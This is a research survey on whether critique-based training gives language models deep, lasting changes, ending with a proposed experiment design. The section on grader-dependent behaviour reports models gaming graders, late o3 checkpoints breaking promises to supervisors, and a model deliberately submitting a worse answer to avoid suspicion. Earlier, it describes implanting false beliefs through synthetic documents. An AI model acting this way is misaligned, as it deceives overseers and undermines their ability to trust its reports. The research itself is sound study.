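If a model improves after self-distillation with feedback, the feedback may not be the cause. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, checked this by running self-distillation on GPT-OSS-120B twice, once with execution feedback in the teacher's context and once with only the task prompt. The task was to write fast programs for graphics processors, and Barnes measured the share of programs that were correct and faster than a reference version.

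| Run | With execution feedback | With the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 28.8% |
| Average | 26.3% | 30.4% |

The prompt alone did better in all three runs, although the runs differed from one another much more than the two methods did. The experiment used five tasks and only a few training steps, with the same tasks for training and testing.

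Both methods also probably taught the model little. In a related experiment with the settings of run 1, the model scored 37.5 percent before any updates, which is between the two results for that run. The model had already trained on 80 similar tasks and could write correct programs almost every time, so speed was its main weakness. The feedback reported how fast a program ran but didn't explain how to make it faster. Barnes suggests that such feedback is redundant when the score already measures speed on a continuous scale. So the experiment shows why a prompt-only run is necessary, but it doesn't show that critiques are useless in training.

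Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, made the same comparison on a larger scale, with mathematics problems and Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The teacher was given either the problem with a worked solution or the problem alone. The largest gains came when the teacher was in "thinking" mode and the student was not. After repeated training on small sets of questions, the 4B and 8B students improved on held-out competition problems by 6 to 11 points when the teacher had the solution and by 16 to 23 points when it had only the problem.

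Most of the improvement therefore came from the difference in mode. A developer who ran only the version with solutions would have seen a sizeable gain on new problems and might have credited the solutions.

Having the solution did help the teacher solve problems. On problems the 8B model had repeatedly failed, it solved 59 percent with the solution and none without it. But across the three sizes, the teacher recognised only 13 to 26 percent of faulty partial answers as faulty, even with the solution. It could apparently finish a problem by following the solution without finding what the student had done wrong.

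The solutions were also of some use in training. When both teacher and student used thinking mode, ordinary self-distillation lowered the models' accuracy by 2 to 4 points after 100 updates. A "purified" version, which discounts whatever the teacher could have predicted from the solution without reading the question, raised it by 1 to 2 points. A critique may be a better guide than a worked solution because it identifies the fault directly, but Qiu and Agarwal's main comparison doesn't test that.

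### Predicting a correction without making it

In a smaller experiment in the same audit, GPT-5.6 Sol did write something like a critique, marking an error in each faulty solution and adding an instruction for repairing it. A teacher given the instruction and the worked solution then continued from the error, and the researchers kept the continuations that reached a correct answer. They trained the 4B and 8B models on these corrections in place of 25, 50 or 100 percent of the usual self-distillation updates.

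They measured how well the trained models predicted corrections to questions outside the training set, using the negative log-likelihood

NLL = −(1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎; W)

where yₜ is the t-th of the correction's n tokens and y₍<t₎ is all the text before it, including the error. A lower value means that the model finds the correction more probable. The more corrections the models had trained on, the lower the value became.

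The models' own behaviour did not improve in the same way. When they continued freely from an error, all three versions reached the right answer less often than models trained by ordinary self-distillation. Starting from the original question, some did slightly better and others worse. Training on corrections alone also lowered accuracy on five sets of competition problems, by 7.25 points for the 4B model and 2.42 for the 8B model, compared with no training.

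A model can get better at predicting corrections without making many more of them, because negative log-likelihood (NLL) is computed for each token with the correction's earlier tokens already given. Suppose a correction has 20 tokens and begins with "Wait". Training raises the probability of "Wait" from 1 to 2 percent, and of each later token from 60 to 80 percent. The average NLL per token falls from 0.72 to 0.41. But when the model writes on its own, it still begins this correction only about twice in 100 attempts, so it rarely uses what it has learned about the other 19 tokens.

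The pilot experiment held out only 25 questions for the 4B model and 20 for the 8B model, so each question was worth 4 or 5 percentage points. The untrained models already answered 86 to 92 percent of them correctly, which left little room to improve. The test could therefore easily have missed a modest benefit. Its results are stronger evidence that the two measures can diverge than that training on corrections never works.

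Learning to predict feedback can help when a model learns to act at the same time. In Song and colleagues' work, feedback modeling produced the best first attempts on the puzzles. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained agents based on Qwen3-8B to predict what a tool or program would return after each action, alongside self-distillation from that feedback. The agents succeeded 6.4 percentage points more often than with SDPO on simulated customer service, and completed 10.7 points more of their goals in AppWorld, which sets tasks across several applications. The feedback was tool output, so the result applies to written critiques only by analogy. In both papers, the evidence for learning is how the models performed on their own after training, since accurate predictions alone could not have established it.

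## How to test whether a trained change is deep

Training can make a correction last after the critique is gone, but the change may still be shallow. A model may explain the corrected rule correctly and still break it, or follow the rule only when the context suggests a grader will score the answer.

### Stating a rule and using it

Linguists distinguish explicit knowledge, which a person can state as a rule, from implicit knowledge, which a person uses without thinking about the rule. A learner who can recite that English verbs take an *-s* after "she" but still says "she go" has only explicit knowledge of that rule. *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Knowledge of a Second Language* (Ellis, 2005) reports that rival schools of linguists agree that acquiring a language means developing implicit knowledge, but disagree about whether practice can turn explicit knowledge into implicit knowledge.

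To measure the two kinds separately, Ellis gave five tests to 91 learners of English and 20 native speakers. The tests covered 17 points of grammar, such as plurals and question tags.

| Test | What people did | Meant to measure | Learners' average | Native speakers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Heard a statement, said whether they agreed with it, then repeated it in correct English | Implicit knowledge | 51% | 94% |
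| Free production | Retold a story aloud within three minutes | Implicit knowledge | 72% | 99% |
| Timed judgment | Decided within a few seconds whether a sentence was grammatical | Implicit knowledge | 54% | 80% |
| Untimed judgment | Judged the same sentences without a time limit | Explicit knowledge | 82% | 96% |
| Rule test | Picked the rule that explained an error and identified grammatical terms | Explicit knowledge | 53% | 57% |

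Learners scored 28 points higher at judging the same sentences when they had time to think. A lack of implicit knowledge can't explain the whole gap, because the time limit also lowered native speakers' scores by 16 points, and unanswered items counted as wrong. The native speakers repeated sentences almost perfectly but did poorly on the rule test, which shows that people can use rules they can't name.

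Ellis then looked for groups of tests whose scores rose and fell together. The three tests with time pressure formed one group. The rule test and the ungrammatical sentences from the untimed judgments formed another. This grouping supports the distinction, but Ellis cautions that no test can isolate one kind of knowledge, because people draw on whatever they know.

In *The comparative effect of direct written corrective feedback and metalinguistic explanation*, Shintani and Ellis (2013) applied the distinction to written feedback. They studied how 43 students in English writing classes in the United States used "a" and "an". One group received corrections of the article errors in their stories, another received a handout explaining the rule, and a control group received neither. After the researchers collected the corrections and handouts, the students rewrote the story, then wrote a new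 one immediately and a third two weeks later. The stories, each written in 20 minutes, were meant to draw mainly on implicit knowledge. An untimed test in which students corrected isolated sentences measured explicit knowledge.

The handout improved both the rewritten story and the new one that followed. Two weeks later, the students' use of the article in a new story was no longer significantly more accurate than at the start. Yet in the same session, they still did better than before on the sentence-correction test, which had them look for errors. The direct corrections had no significant effect on either measure, unlike those in the much larger Dutch experiment. With only 13 to 15 students in each group and one round of feedback, the study can't show that written correction never reaches implicit knowledge.

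A model that recites a critique and repeats the error is in a similar position. For the model that confused percent with percentage points, the tests might look like this, each in a fresh session:

| Test for learners | Counterpart for the model |
|---|---|
| Rule test | Ask when a writer should use "percent" and when "percentage points" |
| Untimed judgment | Show it "turnout rose by 10 percent, from 40 to 50 percent", ask whether the wording is right, and let it reason first |
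| Timed judgment | Ask the same question but require "yes" or "no" as the first word |
| Imitation | Show it the faulty sentence, ask whether the change is good news, then ask it to restate the sentence |
| Free production | Give it raw figures and ask for a report, without mentioning the two measures |

The timed judgment carries over least well from people to models, because a model has no sense of hurry and forbidding it to reason removes computation it might normally use. The tests only compare what a model can describe with what it does, so they don't require any claim about awareness, which is part of explicit knowledge in people.

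Trained models can state what they have learned without using it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that described, among other things, which coding style a grader preferred. In early experiments, the models reliably gave this information when asked directly but often failed to use it in programming tasks. The researchers then changed the training to make the information more prominent, but it still came up rarely in some settings.

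### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

The most thorough tests of depth concern facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts in models and measured "belief depth", the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one that the model learned in its original training. They used 24 facts of four kinds:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
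| An event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with supporting reasons and consequences. They then tried three ways of implanting the fact, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B.

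- **Prompting** leaves the weights unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **Mechanistic editing** alters selected weights to replace one association with another, for example changing the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. The researchers used a method called AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** trains the model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers that treat the fact as true. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web documents, because otherwise the model tended to mention the fact in unrelated answers.

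To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks where the planted fact mattered but did not come up directly. For the cake fact, a model might write code for a smart oven, answer a question about heat safety in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. Mechanistic editing did poorly. Prompted models and document-trained models both used the planted facts widely, though they used the egregious ones less. A test of generality alone would therefore have made an instruction in the context look about as deep as a change in the weights.

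Prompted models often gave up the planted facts when challenged, while document-trained models mostly kept all but some of the least plausible ones. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find the falsehood in a text that stated the planted fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns. Document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade Claude that the fact was true. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken six implanted facts.

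One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So a model's ability to spot an error in a text doesn't show that it has stopped making the error.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model represents the planted facts internally as it represents true ones. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe estimates

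P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at the end of a statement, w and b are numbers fitted on statements known to be true or false, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. With probes fitted on general knowledge, both prompting and synthetic documents usually made the false statement look true and the original fact look false. That is weak evidence of depth, since a prompt could produce it too. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that a conversation alone could shift such a measure.

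The researchers therefore built adversarial probes to find any single direction in the activations that would reveal the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 topics and had it classify the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact had been implanted.

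These probes detected most of the false facts. They missed only plausible facts implanted with synthetic documents. Among these, they missed all the facts about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The facts about later events were easy to implant because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them and the untrained model often already treated them as plausible.

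If an adversarial probe can't detect a trained change, that is evidence that the change is deep. Detection is weaker evidence that the change is shallow. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that difference. A model could also represent a fact in an unusual way and still rely on it.

### From facts to habits

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and note that norms may behave differently. The critique of the turnout summary includes a fact about percentages, but it is also meant to teach the habit of choosing the right measure whenever a percentage changes. Some critiques, such as a complaint that an adviser should have declined an unrelated question, are almost entirely about habits.

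The test of generality is easy to apply here too. Without mentioning the distinction between units, a developer could ask the model for a program that reports changes in vaccination coverage, then check which unit the program prints.

Robustness tests need more care, because the models in *Believe It or Not* did well on them by defending falsehoods. A model with a good habit should keep it after a remark like "just write percent, everybody does", but drop it when percent is the right measure. Depth is how firmly training has established a change, not whether the change is correct, and a wrong correction does more damage if it is deep than if it is shallow.

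Truth probes are the least useful of the three for habits, because habits are neither true nor false. A probe could test how the model represents the rule behind a habit, but the gravity example shows that a model can represent a statement as false and still act on it. The importance of plausibility suggests that a critique may be more likely to have a deep effect if it fits what the model has already learned, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test that for behaviour.

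### Self-correction without success

A model can also learn the outward form of a correction. Two experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples of self-correction, and their results seem to conflict.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, distracted models by altering their activations. While a model explained how to calculate a probability, for instance, the researchers kept adding a pattern associated with an unrelated subject, such as body positions. The answer drifted off topic. Occasionally the model stopped, wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!", and started again. A judge model scored each attempt, which gives

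recovery rate = restart rate × share of restarts that improve the answer

Without any special training, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its answers. About half of those restarts improved the answer, so its recovery rate was 3.8 percent. The smaller models stayed below 1 percent.

To train the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses that began off topic, admitted the error and then answered properly. They trained only on the part from the admission onwards, so that the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. The model restarted more often when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. That share is weak evidence of skill, because a second attempt of the same average quality as the first would score higher about half the time.

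Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models often corrected the user's error and left their own alone. Tsui measures this with

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

and found an average of 64.5 percent across 14 models. Tsui then fine-tuned the Llama model on 5,306 traces of step-by-step reasoning that included mistakes and corrections. More than 98 percent of them came from outside mathematics, but the blind spot shrank on all three tests, including the two sets of maths problems.

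| Test | Blind spot before training | Blind spot after training | Errors in its own answer that it put right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 61.9% |
| School maths with inserted errors | 97.1% | 34.7% | 36.3% |
| Maths solutions with errors made by models | 88.9% | 21.2% | 23.2% |

The model got better at correcting its own errors, so the fall in this ratio can't be due only to the model getting worse at correcting users' errors. Accuracy on users' errors can't exceed 100 percent, so a blind spot of 97.1 percent means the untrained model corrected at most 2.9 percent of the errors in its own school-maths answers. After training, it corrected 36.3 percent. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 17.1 and 11.1 percent for the untrained model on the other two tests, and the model improved on those as well.

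The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because Tsui counted correct final answers. That count rises if a model tries to correct itself more often, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. McKenzie and colleagues' recovery rate rose for that reason.

The cause of the error also differed. In Tsui's tests the error was only text, but in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment the disturbance continued while the model tried to recover. When they gave the 70-billion-parameter model the opening of an off-topic answer without the disturbance, it restarted more often and succeeded about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent under the disturbance. The disturbance may have limited how much training could improve recovery. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest that training could have taught the model the wording of a restart without the underlying ability. They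 tested only one training recipe and did not train the model while disturbing it, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Tsui's model, by contrast, probably already had much of the ability it needed. Adding "Wait" after an error, with no training, shrank the blind spot by an average of 89.3 percent across the 14 models. The traces may mainly have taught the model when to use a skill it already had, which would explain why examples from other subjects helped with mathematics. In Corder's terms, these errors were slips, and if a model lacked the knowledge instead, the same training might only make it announce corrections more often.

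Gains in everyday use may be smaller. Most of Tsui's tests inserted errors that the model had not made. When models' own uncorrected errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

Fixing particular mistakes also seems to transfer less widely. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) retrained a small part of a model's weights on corrected versions of maths answers it had got wrong. Accuracy rose from 6 to 75.5 percent on the problems chosen for repair and from 80 to 91 percent on GSM8K, the collection those problems came from. On a different collection, MATH-500, it rose from 75 to 78 percent. So the repair removed more than half of the model's errors on GSM8K but only about an eighth on MATH-500.

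### Behaviour that depends on the grader

Even a change that lasts and transfers may depend on what the model expects a grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues call this dependence "reward-seeking". In one example they selected, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

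Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model then behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intention. Telling the model that the grader rewards something else doesn't reliably distinguish the two, since the model may treat the statement as a test. GPT-5.5 treated it as a test in another selected example and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

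The researchers' solution, summarised in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, was to plant the information with synthetic documents. They trained two copies of the same model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who preferred for-loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

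grader gap = rate(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where the rate is how often the model's code has feature f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The grader and users must have opposing preferences for this test to work. In earlier trials with only one preference, models tended to assume that other people wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to serve the user. The documents also never described models acting on the preferences, because a trained model could have imitated such descriptions.

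The method passed two checks. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whether the researchers had trained a model to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. It also gave a gap of 86 points instead of 33 for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

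The researchers found the same pattern in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
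|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded completion, and the late version's were nearly 70 times as high. Someone who tested only the copy in the last column would have concluded that further training made the model more honest.

These figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, because the versions tested had no safety training. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The method could also miss some of a model's sensitivity to graders, because the planted information did not always come up during a task.

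Models other than o3 also show signs of recognising when they are being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal signals that distinguished environments where the grading could be exploited from those where it could not. The distinction grew during training, and suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training score. A Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

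Most of these findings are weaker evidence than the contrastive experiment, because a model can recognise a grader without obeying it. They still show that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use, even if the model never mentions the test.

A model's tendency to seek reward can outlast the lesson of any single critique. Suppose a developer trains two models on critiques of election summaries, using a judge model that rewards the correct use of "percentage points". One model learns the difference between percent and percentage points, while the other learns to work out what the judge rewards. Both write correct summaries in fresh sessions, and both may also use the terms correctly when writing about vaccination rates and mortgages if they expect a similar judge. But if the second model comes to expect a grader that rewards dramatic headlines, it may go back to writing "Turnout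 jumps 10 percent".

More training may not fix this. As Højmark and colleagues argue, penalising the bad headline may teach the second model only what this grader rewards. The habit of working out what graders reward can help on almost every task, while the distinction between percent and percentage points helps only when a percentage changes. Training therefore has many more chances to reinforce the habit than the critique's intended lesson.

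## A test design that separates learning from compliance

No experiment described so far combines all the controls needed to show learning. A small team could combine most of them in one experiment on an open model, whose weights anyone can download and train. The version below tests critiques of a common fault, stating uncertain claims too confidently. Training can encourage this fault. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

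*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) comes closest to the combined design. Zhang and Lin let an agent fail a task, then gave it feedback until its work was accepted. They saved a record of the episode before and after the repair, and had the agent attempt a related task with each record and with none. On 100 pairs of insurance and consulting tasks, the agent passed 23 percent of the new tasks with the full record of the failure, 67 percent with the full record of the repair, and 42 percent with no record. Comparing only the two records would suggest that the repair added 44 percentage points, but 19 of those points arise because the agent did worse with the failure record than with no record. The study tested records in the agent's context, not changes to its weights, and did not test wrong or irrelevant feedback.

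### Tasks with a known answer

In each task of the proposed experiment, the model reads six short research findings about health and writes a summary for the public. The team invents the findings so the model can't rely on what it already knows. Three findings have strong evidence and three have weak evidence. A weak one might be that a nasal spray shortens colds by a day, based on 40 volunteers and no comparison group. A good summary qualifies that claim but states the well-supported findings plainly.

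Each packet has a second version that swaps the strong and weak evidence, so that six large randomised trials now support the nasal spray. A model that writes "may shorten colds" for both versions has learned the phrase but not when to use it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) used a similar method to test whether models apply a user's preference only when appropriate, keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation.

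The experiment needs four kinds of task:

- **The same text.** The model revises the summary that was criticised.
- **A new text of the same kind.** It summarises a new health packet.
- **A new text of another kind.** It writes a report on a software outage from a packet of possible causes, some with strong evidence and some with weak.
- **Cases where following the critique would be a mistake.** The well-supported findings in every packet serve this purpose.

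### Five kinds of critique

The model writes a draft for each packet. The team keeps the drafts that overstate at least one weak finding and correctly state at least one strong finding. The model then revises these same drafts in each of five arms, or treatment groups.

| Arm | Message after the draft | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | "Please revise this summary and improve it where you can." | The effect of a second try |
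| Irrelevant critique | "The order of the findings is hard to follow. Group them by illness." | The effect of receiving any criticism |
| Wrong critique | "You present the vaccine's benefit as certain. The evidence is too weak for that." (The evidence is strong.) | Deference |
| Valid critique | "You present the spray's benefit as certain. The evidence is too weak for that." | Use of the critique |
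| Valid critique with the answer | The same, plus a corrected sentence to use | Echo |

The wrong and valid critiques differ only in the finding they name, so the model can't tell them apart by tone or length. The valid critique names only one finding even when the draft overstates several, so the team can also check whether the model fixes the others.

The wrong critique matters because objections can lower a model's accuracy overall. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that two small models abandoned about 42 percent of their right answers after a scripted objection and corrected only about 13 percent of their wrong ones. At those rates, objecting to every answer improves accuracy only if fewer than about one in four answers were initially right.

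The model also needs enough tokens to reason about the objection. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged models' answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to reply, its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent of its wrong answers and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A tight length limit could therefore make a model look more deferential than it is.

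### Three conditions

**With the critique in view**, the model revises its draft and then summarises a new packet in the same conversation. Each conversation includes only one new packet, so earlier summaries don't influence later ones.

**In a fresh session**, the model sees only the new packet, with memory features off. Before training, the five arms are identical in this condition because nothing carries the critiques over. Instead of comparing arms, the team can run the same tasks twice and compare the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. In Kaplan's main null test, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A much larger difference would suggest a stored note, a changed model or a fault in the set-up.

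**After training**, the team tests five copies of the model in fresh sessions on new packets. It fine-tunes each copy on the revised summaries from one arm, with only the packet as input. All copies train on the same packets, with the same number of examples and the same settings. The main comparison is between the valid-critique and no-critique copies, because training on any revised summaries could change how a model writes. For the same reason, Kaplan compared models trained on harmful medical advice with models trained on correct advice about the same questions. Kaplan worked alone and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples through a commercial service, so a small team could train at this scale.

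If the model can reason before it answers, the team should test it with reasoning both on and off, because testing in only one mode could miss most of what training changed. Kaplan measured how often a model declined opportunities to expand its own resources or role. When three quarters of the training advice was harmful, this rate fell by 30 points with reasoning off and by about 1 point with reasoning on.

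Each arm also needs at least two training runs with different random seeds. With only one run per arm, a difference between copies might come from chance in training, and adding test tasks would not reveal this.

### Scoring

Counting errors per text rewards a model for writing less. A summary that overstates one weak finding and leaves out the other two has one error, the same as a summary that overstates one and qualifies two correctly. The scorer should therefore classify every finding in the packet as qualified, stated plainly, left out or misreported. The score for weak findings is the share of all weak findings in the packet that the model reports and qualifies, so an omission can't count as a success.

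Using a fixed list of findings also avoids the need to divide long texts carefully into claims. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training models to match their wording to their uncertainty on question-answering tasks, and notes that longer texts would require this step.

The team should also record the length of each text, the number of hedging words, and refusals. A refusal contains no overstated claims, so it would get a perfect score on a simple error count. A program can count the hedges, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses one that flags answers with no hedging words. But an answer with a single "may" anywhere passes that check, so it can't replace scoring each finding.

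Scorers should not know which arm a text came from. The team can remove apologies and references to the critique, shuffle the texts, and give scorers only the packet and the summary. If a judge model does the scoring, it should classify each finding rather than choose the better summary. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that judge models were biased against hedged wording while human judges were not, so a judge model asked for an overall preference might penalise the change that the critique requested. People should check a sample of the judge model's classifications.

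Keyword matching is risky too. In Aamir and Bin Adil's tests, a program that searched for the correct answer's text underestimated by 18 to 24 points how often models gave up right answers.

Finally, the scorer compares each revision with its draft to see whether the model damaged anything that was right, such as a number or a plainly stated strong finding. This kind of damage occurred in tests by Yen and colleagues.

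### Overgeneralisation

A learner overgeneralises by applying a rule where it doesn't belong. An English speaker who says "I met a man on the train" has a specific man in mind but uses "a" because the listener doesn't know which man. Kim (2021), in *When being specific is not enough*, tested 84 Korean college students before and after teaching them about articles. The students tended to choose "the" when the speaker had something specific in mind, even if the listener couldn't identify it.

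A test that looks only for missing articles would not detect this. Applied linguists have two measures that treat it differently:

suppliance in obligatory contexts = correct uses / places that require the form

target-like use = correct uses / (places that require the form + uses where it doesn't belong)

Pica applied both to the speech of 18 adults learning English and got substantially different accuracy figures.

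Models also apply corrections to tasks where they don't fit. In one case that Zhang and Lin selected, a user had approved a repair that valued future payments with full-year discounting, which treats each payment as arriving at the end of a year. The next task explicitly asked for mid-year discounting. The agent calculated the value both ways but submitted the full-year result. It passed the same task when it had no record of the earlier episode, or a record of only the failure.

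*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model applied written feedback only where it was relevant, using 100 pieces of feedback. One piece asked for code without explanations in answer to specific Python questions, so it should affect "Write a basic Queue class in Python" but not "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" With the feedback in its context, the model scored 0.68 for following it where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1. But its behaviour also changed by 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the feedback did not apply. A training method that included examples of where not to apply the feedback reduced this change to 0.15, but the score for following the feedback also fell, to 0.56. Some of the unwanted change may be random variation, because the measure counts differences in either direction.

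Newer models still have a similar problem with stored preferences. Lu and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on pairs of situations in which a stored preference fitted only one. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of the scored pairs. In one case, a user who drank only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-serve urn, and Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and buying coffee elsewhere.

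Deciding in advance where a correction applies is safer than asking a judge model afterwards. *PersEvalBench* (2026) found that judge models often mistake failing to use relevant information about a user for using information that doesn't apply. In the proposed experiment, the evidence in the packet determines whether a hedge belongs.

### A worked example

The results in this example are invented. With the critique in view, the model revises 200 drafts in each arm. It qualifies the targeted weak finding in 20 percent of drafts without a critique, 21 percent after an irrelevant critique, 80 percent after a valid critique and 95 percent after a valid critique with the answer. The valid critique therefore raises the repair rate by 60 percentage points over a second try without a critique.

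After a wrong critique, the model needlessly qualifies the targeted strong finding in 30 percent of drafts. Without a critique, it does this to the same findings in 5 percent. Subtracting the changes that happen anyway gives

discrimination = (80 − 20) − (30 − 5) = 35 points

The model responds to the evidence as well as to the objection, but it still yields to many wrong critiques.

The team then trains the copies and tests them on new health packets in fresh sessions.

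| Model | Weak findings qualified | Weak findings overstated | Weak findings left out | Strong findings needlessly qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 55% | 5% | 6% |
| Trained on revisions without critique | 48% | 46% | 6% | 8% |
| Trained on revisions after valid critique | 68% | 22% | 10% | 20% |

The difference in differences for correctly qualified findings is

(68 − 40) − (48 − 40) = 20 points

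Both copies started as the same model, so the two 40s cancel and the result is simply 68 − 48.

The advantage is 24 points when measured by overstated findings instead. The extra 4 points come from findings the valid-critique copy left out, so they reflect avoidance rather than better judgement.

Overgeneralisation is the extra hedging of strong findings:

20 − 8 = 12 points

The critiques made the model hedge weak findings 20 points more often, but they also made it hedge strong findings 12 points more often. Much of the apparent improvement is therefore a general increase in hedging. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well the model distinguishes weak from strong evidence, grew from 40 points in the no-critique copy to 48 in the valid-critique copy. Target-like use also accounts for the hedging of strong findings. With 100 findings of each kind, the valid-critique copy scores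 68 / (100 + 20), or 57 percent, and the no-critique copy scores 48 / (100 + 8), or 44 percent, which reduces the valid-critique copy's advantage from 20 points to about 12.

On outage reports, the valid-critique copy correctly qualifies 55 percent of the weakly supported causes and the no-critique copy 50 percent. Whether this 5-point advantage is evidence of transfer depends on the number of tasks.

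### How many tasks the experiment needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to compare two models that do the same tasks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

- n is the number of independent tasks, and K is the number of answers that each model gives to each task.
- δ is the difference to detect, here 0.10, or ten percentage points.
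- 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.
- ω² is how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are how much each model's answers vary when it repeats the same task.

Miller's illustrative values are 1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for each σ². A pilot run would give better ones. With Miller's values, a ten-point difference requires:

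| Answers to each task | Tasks needed | Answers from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 349 | 349 |
| 4 | 153 | 612 |
| 10 | 114 | 1,140 |
| Unlimited | 88 | – |

Extra answers reduce the randomness within each task, but they can't show how the models would do on other tasks. Suppose a team collects 18 answers to each of 20 packets. If it treats the 360 answers as independent, it will calculate that it can detect a difference of about 10 points. The correct figure is about 23 points, because the team has still tested only 20 packets.

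Findings in the same packet aren't independent, and neither are a packet and its twin, so each pair counts as one task. Kaplan likewise used six paraphrases of each of 30 questions but counted 30 independent units, not 180. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error, a measure of uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations.

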